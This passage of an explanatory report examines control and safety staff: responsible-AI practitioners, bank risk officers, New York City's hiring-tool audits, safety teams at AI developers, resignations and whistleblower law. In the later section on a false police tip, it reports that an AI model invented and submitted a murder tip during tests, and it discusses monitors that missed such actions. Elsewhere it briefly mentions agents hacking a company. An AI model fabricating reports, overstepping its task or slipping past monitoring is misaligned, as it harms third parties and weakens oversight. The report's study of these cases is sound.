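An objection is also easier to act on if it comes early. Before the insurer signs the contract, asking for a review screen that shows the customer's file might add $50,000 to the price. A week before launch, the same request might delay the project by six months, and by then somebody has promised the savings to investors.

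A written objection is harder to ignore than a spoken one. If the minutes contain the officer's warning, an executive who overrules her has to put his name to that decision. A court may later order the firm to give the minutes to customers' lawyers. That possibility also gives the firm's own lawyers a reason to ask her to raise objections by phone instead.

### Responsible-AI work since 2019

Responsible-AI staff test AI systems for problems such as bias, document how the systems work, and advise the teams that build them. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work. They started with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research from 2018 to August 2025 that drew on people working in industry. Of the 161,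 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments.

A 2019 interview study by Metcalf and colleagues, one of the earliest, describes practitioners whose companies told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful biases. At the time, testing for fairness mostly depended on individual enthusiasts. Developers came across biases by accident, or began an informal test after a chat with a colleague.

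Deng and colleagues found that awareness and routines have improved since then. More companies have regular procedures for fairness testing, and some have made checklists and internal audits mandatory. A few count good documentation toward employees' performance targets. The most convincing comparison comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Most of the other comparisons involve different people at different companies. Later researchers could also recruit employees with responsible-AI job titles, who would naturally describe more routines than the developers in earlier studies.

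More than 120 of the studies reported that people doing this work often lacked the necessary training. In one, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model.

A system can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at an insurer, which uses AI to choose whom to interview. Fifty of the men and 35 of the women are qualified. The system picks 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, so it treats qualified men and women equally. But it picks 40% of all the men and only 28% of all the women. A responsible-AI specialist who doesn't understand the difference between these metrics can't object when a manager reports only the first result.

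More than 120 studies also mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and burnout. The people whose product they were checking often set their schedules and budgets, which left time for only a superficial test. Leaders pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, and some said colleagues avoided responsible-AI work because other projects had better resources. Support was weakest at startups, which were struggling to survive.

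Nearly every department says it needs more money, so these complaints don't prove that companies spend too little on responsible AI. The field is small, and the same people may have taken part in several studies. But the accounts of what went wrong are specific. A tester who says she ran a superficial bias test because the product team gave her no time for a deeper one is describing a failed control, whatever the right budget would have been. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they had little to gain from finding that the AI industry neglects this work.

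The review also found that practitioners had more success getting leaders' attention when they could point to a law, a customer's demand or long-term damage to the company's reputation. If they appeal to profit, the company may drop the work whenever it stops being profitable. Several researchers reported that companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

### Promoting ethics at personal risk

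Employees who cannot stop a launch have to rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied AI ethics workers at technology companies and found that policies, practices and outcomes were disconnected from one another. Leaders had endorsed principles but provided little structure for applying them, and product teams worked toward performance metrics. The ethics workers therefore relied on influence and personal charisma. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to win support from one team after another.

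Relying on persuasion rather than written procedures often put responsible-AI staff at high personal risk. Suppose an ethics specialist at an insurer persuades a product manager to delay a launch by a month for a bias test, and the manager misses a target. If the test finds nothing, he may blame her for his lost bonus, and she will need his help with the next system. If she had been following a written procedure, he could have blamed the procedure instead.

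Ali and colleagues found that the risks of speaking up may be especially acute for ethics workers from marginalized backgrounds. This is a problem for companies that hire such people partly to notice harms that others miss. Because the research was qualitative, it can explain how the risks arise but can't show how many ethics workers suffer for speaking up.

Relying on influence also weakens the control itself. If teams test their systems because one specialist they like and respect asks them to, the testing may stop when she takes another job. The committees and mandatory checklists in the more recent studies should reduce this problem, but only if the people who run them can delay a launch.

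### Risk managers at American banks

Interviews can't show whether stronger control staff prevent losses. The best evidence comes from banks, whose public filings describe their risk managers and whose losses show up in their stock prices. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was:

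- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

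The job title of chief risk officer reveals little on its own. In 1994, 40% of the banks studied had one, and by 2008 all of them did, including those that suffered in the financial crisis. Rank varied more, and even in 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's "tail risk", the danger of very large losses, as the average fall in its stock on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower than otherwise expected, which would reduce the typical fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%. A comparison between different banks gave a smaller difference, about 5%.

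Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better stock returns and lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

However, a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer might not be what lowers the risk. Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a bank could also become more cautious and then both cut its risks and strengthen the officer's role. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this using the controls that banks introduced after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. They predicted each bank's later index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower tail risk remained, and a bank's own shift toward caution can't explain what those other banks did.

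This makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that risk managers restrained their banks. Banks of similar size often have similar customers and businesses, so something else they shared could have affected their losses. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations are partly true. They also couldn't establish which decisions the risk managers had changed. Banks with a higher index seemed at first to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but this difference lost statistical significance after a better adjustment for size.

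In the study, lower tail risk during the crisis was mainly associated with the board's oversight, while higher profits were associated with the risk officer's relative pay. Neither factor accounted for all the results, so the study doesn't suggest that the insurer could solve its problem by giving its compliance officer a raise. An officer with high standing probably needs directors who understand her warnings and meet often enough to hear them.

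Banks that did badly in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more afterward than other banks did. So a firm can't count on a bad experience to give its control staff more power.

### When the paperwork becomes the standard

Ellul and Yerramilli also considered whether banks appoint risk managers with no real power merely to satisfy supervisors. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a broader theory of how such symbolic compliance can come to count as obeying the law.

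Edelman studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers wrote antidiscrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as good practice. Judges began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked. Meyer and Rowan had explained why organizations keep rules they don't follow, and Edelman added that such rules can change what courts expect of other organizations.

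Symbolic measures can still do some good. A company that opens a complaint office for show may hire somebody who takes complaints seriously. But if a cheap procedure satisfies a judge, legal staff have little reason to pay for a better one.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much can depend on a definition. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose people for jobs or promotions have had to hire an independent auditor to test it for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

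The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. For the insurer's hiring tool, which picked 28% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the insurer could publish the ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

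The insurer might not have to publish anything, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit that phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

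Suppose the insurer ranks candidates by a weighted average of an AI score (40%), an interview (30%) and a writing test (30%). The law applies. A lawyer then suggests changing the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%. The insurer can now argue that the law doesn't apply, even though it uses the same software and a low AI score hurts a candidate almost as much as before.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the documents the law requires from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. One that posted nothing might not use an automated hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. It might also have received a bad audit and not published it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and Wright and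 colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most of the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had the most reason to conclude that the law didn't cover them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.7 would help plaintiffs. A lawyer concerned only with the employer's liability might therefore advise the employer not to publish its audit and to risk the fine.

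Auditors have a lot of freedom too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit can omit some historical data, such as particular periods, if the employer discloses this. The rules also let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the company, but the company still chooses the auditor.

The city did not look closely at the results. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Enforcement relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One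 caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for a consulting firm that offers help with these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The 32 companies had at least published something, so a company that had wrongly decided the law didn't cover it would not have been on the list. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that the department did have this power but rarely used it.

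Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the department early in the year with more money and staff, and that automated decision-making was among the early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

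More inspectors will help most if they question employers that haven't posted an audit. Otherwise, stricter enforcement could fall mainly on the few that have, giving the rest another reason not to publish. DLA Piper advises companies to consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets companies withhold such advice from legal opponents. The review may help a company find and fix a biased tool, but job applicants won't learn what the lawyers found.

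### Are control staff needless brakes?

Product teams often think that control staff slow them down without any benefit, and they have a serious case. A compliance officer gets the blame if she approves a system that harms customers, but if she blocks a good one, few customers will ever know why they waited longer for their money. She therefore has a reason to be too cautious. She may also exaggerate legal dangers, since they persuade leaders to fund her work. And if she doesn't understand her own tests, they delay the system without protecting the firm.

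The bank study gives the critics some support. Outside the crisis years, banks with stronger risk management had no higher stock returns than others. Protection against rare disasters, like fire insurance, is bound to look wasteful in most years. But over the whole period these banks earned higher profits relative to their assets, so the controls don't seem to have made them less profitable. More profitable banks may also have been better able to afford the controls.

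A review is worth its cost if it prevents serious harm often enough. Suppose the compliance officer delays ten AI systems by two months each, and each would have saved the insurer $50,000 a month. The delays cost $1 million. If one of the ten would have caused $3 million of harm and she stops it, the insurer saves $2 million overall. If only one system in 100 is that dangerous, she prevents an average of $300,000 of harm for every $1 million of delay. The insurer breaks even when one system in 30 is dangerous, if she recognizes all the dangerous ones.

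The insurer can also make the reviews cheaper. If it can tell that two of the ten systems pose most of the danger, it can delay only those, at a cost of $200,000. If the officer starts her review while the IT department is still installing a system, she may not delay it at all. Reviews that people complain are slow sometimes just began too late, which may be the product team's fault.

To test her judgment, the insurer could have her write down before each launch what she expects to go wrong. A year later, someone outside both departments would compare her predictions with customers' appeals. For systems she blocked, the insurer could run the software on old claims without sending the replies, and count the wrong refusals. It shouldn't expect her to be right most of the time, because with the figures above, she could be wrong about nine systems out of ten and still be worth listening to.

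## Safety staff inside the companies that build advanced AI

Safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrain the product their employer exists to sell. They test new models for dangerous abilities, monitor what the models do, and work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. An AI company that delays its next model may lose customers to a rival that didn't wait, whereas an insurer can still sell insurance if its AI drafting system is two months late.

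### Computing power, launch dates and equity

Safety researchers need the same scarce chips as the product and research teams. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power a week. The product team wants 600 to serve customers, the research team wants 500 to train the next model, and the safety team wants 100, so the company has to turn down requests for 200 units. The product team can promise revenue this month and the research team can promise a better model this year, but the safety team may have nothing to show except a report that found no problem. All three teams have reason to lobby for computing power, just as the insurer's departments lobbied for exemptions from human review.

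Launch dates put pressure on testing because it comes last. If a company plans six weeks of tests but training finishes three weeks late, it can either postpone the launch or halve the tests. By then, executives may have promised customers the date.

Employees also own shares or options in the company, often worth far more than a year's salary. If a delay lowers the company's value by 2%, a tester with $4 million in shares loses $80,000 on paper. But shares also lose value if a model causes a disaster, so an employee who expects to hold them for ten years has a reason to be careful. An employee who has already sold some shares can better afford to resign.

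Outsiders learn about these conflicts mostly from departing employees, company statements and leaks. People who resign in protest are unhappier than those who stay, companies publish what they can defend, and leakers choose which documents to pass on. A safety researcher who talks her boss out of a risky launch rarely makes the news, because she still works there and her contract probably forbids her to discuss it. So the public record probably exaggerates how often safety staff lose. It also misses the cases where they saw a problem and didn't bother to object.

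### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this work, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

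Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". In August 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

Altman's version differs from the original promise. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled that every year, reaching 800 in the fourth year. Under the original wording, the team could claim 20 units, or 2.5% of that year's total. Under Altman's version, safety work would get 160 units, but the company could count much more as safety work, such as filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept either promise without published figures on how it divided its computing power. Fortune's sources may have sympathized with the team, but Leike's public complaint supports the sources' account.

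### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires public risk reports, which the company issues every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

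Kaplan's argument is somewhat persuasive, because if a careful company stops and three careless ones don't, the careless ones will build the most advanced models. But every competing company can make the same argument, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise.

The change also matters inside the company. Under the old policy, an employee who thought a model too dangerous to train could point to a written commitment. Now she has to persuade executives that stopping is worthwhile even if rivals continue, much like the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues studied. But a strict rule also gives people a reason to find that a model falls just short of the danger threshold. If removing the rule makes the risk reports more candid, safety staff would benefit from that, but it will be clear whether this happens only if someone outside the company can check the reports.

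### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as writing of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (TechSpot, 2026). He had helped make the models more capable rather than working as a safety researcher.

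*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. These were his own views, not a formal company statement. His reply suggests that senior safety staff at Anthropic can openly criticize the company, but it is not evidence that their criticism changes what the company does.

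David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, criticized how the company works. He had been there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That averages one report every three and a half months. In an Atlantic essay in October, he wrote that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

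Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", and the case for it is that people find faults in use that no laboratory test would reveal. That works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. Robinson argues that they may not stay small, and OpenAI's general reply that it continues to improve its safety measures doesn't address this.

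OpenAI does sometimes stop a project, as it did in September 2026 when it scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson wrote in the newsletter Transformer that this looked like the right decision but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The company had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms.

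The dates come from the police statement, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026):

| Date | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, which suggests weak monitoring. An executive who wanted to hide the incident could have caused only the last nine days of delay. During those nine days, Anthropic may have been checking the facts, consulting lawyers or preparing to notify other agencies. It also briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government websites.

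Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a search through the records of recent internal tests for cases where a model had broken out of its test environment. That search could have worked as intended and still missed the tip. It covered unreleased models, whereas Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, and sending a form to a public website isn't a breakout.

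The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If Anthropic had kept quiet, the public might never have found out. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, but relying on developers to do so also means that one that never searches its records can look safer than one that does.

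Only Anthropic could have stopped the tests. By late August, it had an automatic alarm that could block a model's action, end the task and alert a person. But Anthropic had designed the alarm to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access, so it might not have gone off when Claude used a form on a page it was supposed to visit. After finding the tip and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

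Researchers who need the live web for their tests now have to wait, which gives them a reason to press for an early end to the restriction. Anthropic itself will decide when the monitoring is good enough. The company said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier. That assessment seems right for a tip that went to spam, but it was luck that the police website filtered it out.

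### Leaving or speaking up

Coxon and Robinson left, while Hubinger stayed and criticized the company. The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them stay longer, which gives them more time to try to change it.

Employees' objections usually carry more weight when managers fear they will quit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He returned within five days. The board had the authority to remove him, but the staff could have taken most of the company's value with them. They had a financial interest too, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company's survival.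 Some probably also trusted Altman or thought the board had handled the dismissal badly. Safety staff have never made a threat on that scale, and a company can replace 20 people more easily than 700.

Resignations can weaken dissent inside a company, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. Suppose ten members of a 30-person safety team would object in writing to a hasty launch. If eight of them resign, executives have only two objectors to overrule, and the company can still say it has a safety team of 22.

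In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged employees to leave, though he granted that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because the others would be less responsible.

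Bengio offered an alternative employer, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore benefits if people take his advice. That doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to ask how many of the people who leave could find work where they would do more good.

Employees who stay can reply that somebody will build these models whether or not they resign. In the 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, argued that even at a company whose leaders mostly ignore the risks, a handful of concerned employees might get safeguards adopted if these take few resources and don't inconvenience anyone else. An outsider with the same ideas couldn't install the safeguards. If the employee who finds false police tips resigns,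 her replacement may look less carefully.

This argument can justify staying in almost any circumstances. Hirschman noticed this in US officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in the government. They told themselves that things would be worse without them, and their bosses came to treat them as official dissenters, expecting their objections but not having to act on them. Coxon gave TIME a similar account, which Bengio quotes, of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

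Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully escape a harm that affects everyone by leaving the organization that causes it. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad toaster, a researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with what it builds. Resigning then makes most sense as a way to speak up more freely or effectively.

Joe Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety. Benton thought it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of agents hacked another company. An evaluator can publish criticism that an employee might have to keep confidential, but often needs the company's permission to see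 the evidence.

Whether an employee should stay or leave probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who thinks the race is reckless contributes to it every day, and has less chance than a safety tester to reduce the danger. Coxon's decision is therefore easier to defend than a call for everyone who cares about safety to leave. An employee who stays could guard against the official dissenter's mistake by writing down what would make her resign and showing it to a friend outside the company. The friend would then notice if it happened and she found a new reason to stay.

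### Whistleblower protection

Even after leaving a company, safety staff may have a financial reason not to criticize it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that it would change the paperwork. OpenAI then released former employees from these agreements.

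Whistleblower laws protect some people from retaliation when they report wrongdoing. Most of these laws cover reports of illegal acts, so they may not protect someone who reports a practice that is dangerous but legal. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this lack of protection in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

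California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap in whistleblower protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main proposal for a federal law, would go further. In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

| | Whom it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Certain people inside the company, California's attorney general, federal authorities |
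| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law and serious dangers from AI, even where no law forbids them | The employer, federal authorities, Congress |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false police tip falls far below that threshold. An employee who reported only the tip would need to show that she reasonably suspected a breach of SB 53 itself, or rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts.

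SB 53's special protection also depends on who counts as an employee. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside it, because assessing safety risks wasn't his job. Somebody in Robinson's role would have a much better claim, but SB 53 doesn't protect employees who publish an essay in The Atlantic. A contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities isn't covered either, because contractors aren't employees.

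SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to let covered employees report dangers anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates on the report and inform its officers and directors every quarter. This channel can get a warning past a manager who would have softened it, though on a team of five the boss may easily guess who wrote it.

The EU rules cover more kinds of workers and sometimes protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But each member country enforces the protection through its own law, so it may be of little use to a researcher employed and dismissed in San Francisco. The rules also cover only breaches of law, so an employee who thinks her company is reckless but complies with the AI Act has nothing to report under them.

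Companies also have legitimate secrets. An employee who publishes a model's security weaknesses could help criminals, and one who leaks product plans isn't exposing wrongdoing. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company in such a case is protecting secrets or punishing critics. A protected channel to a regulator helps with both problems, because employees can use it without making the information public.

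The federal bill would let workers who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop employers from making them sign these rights away. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
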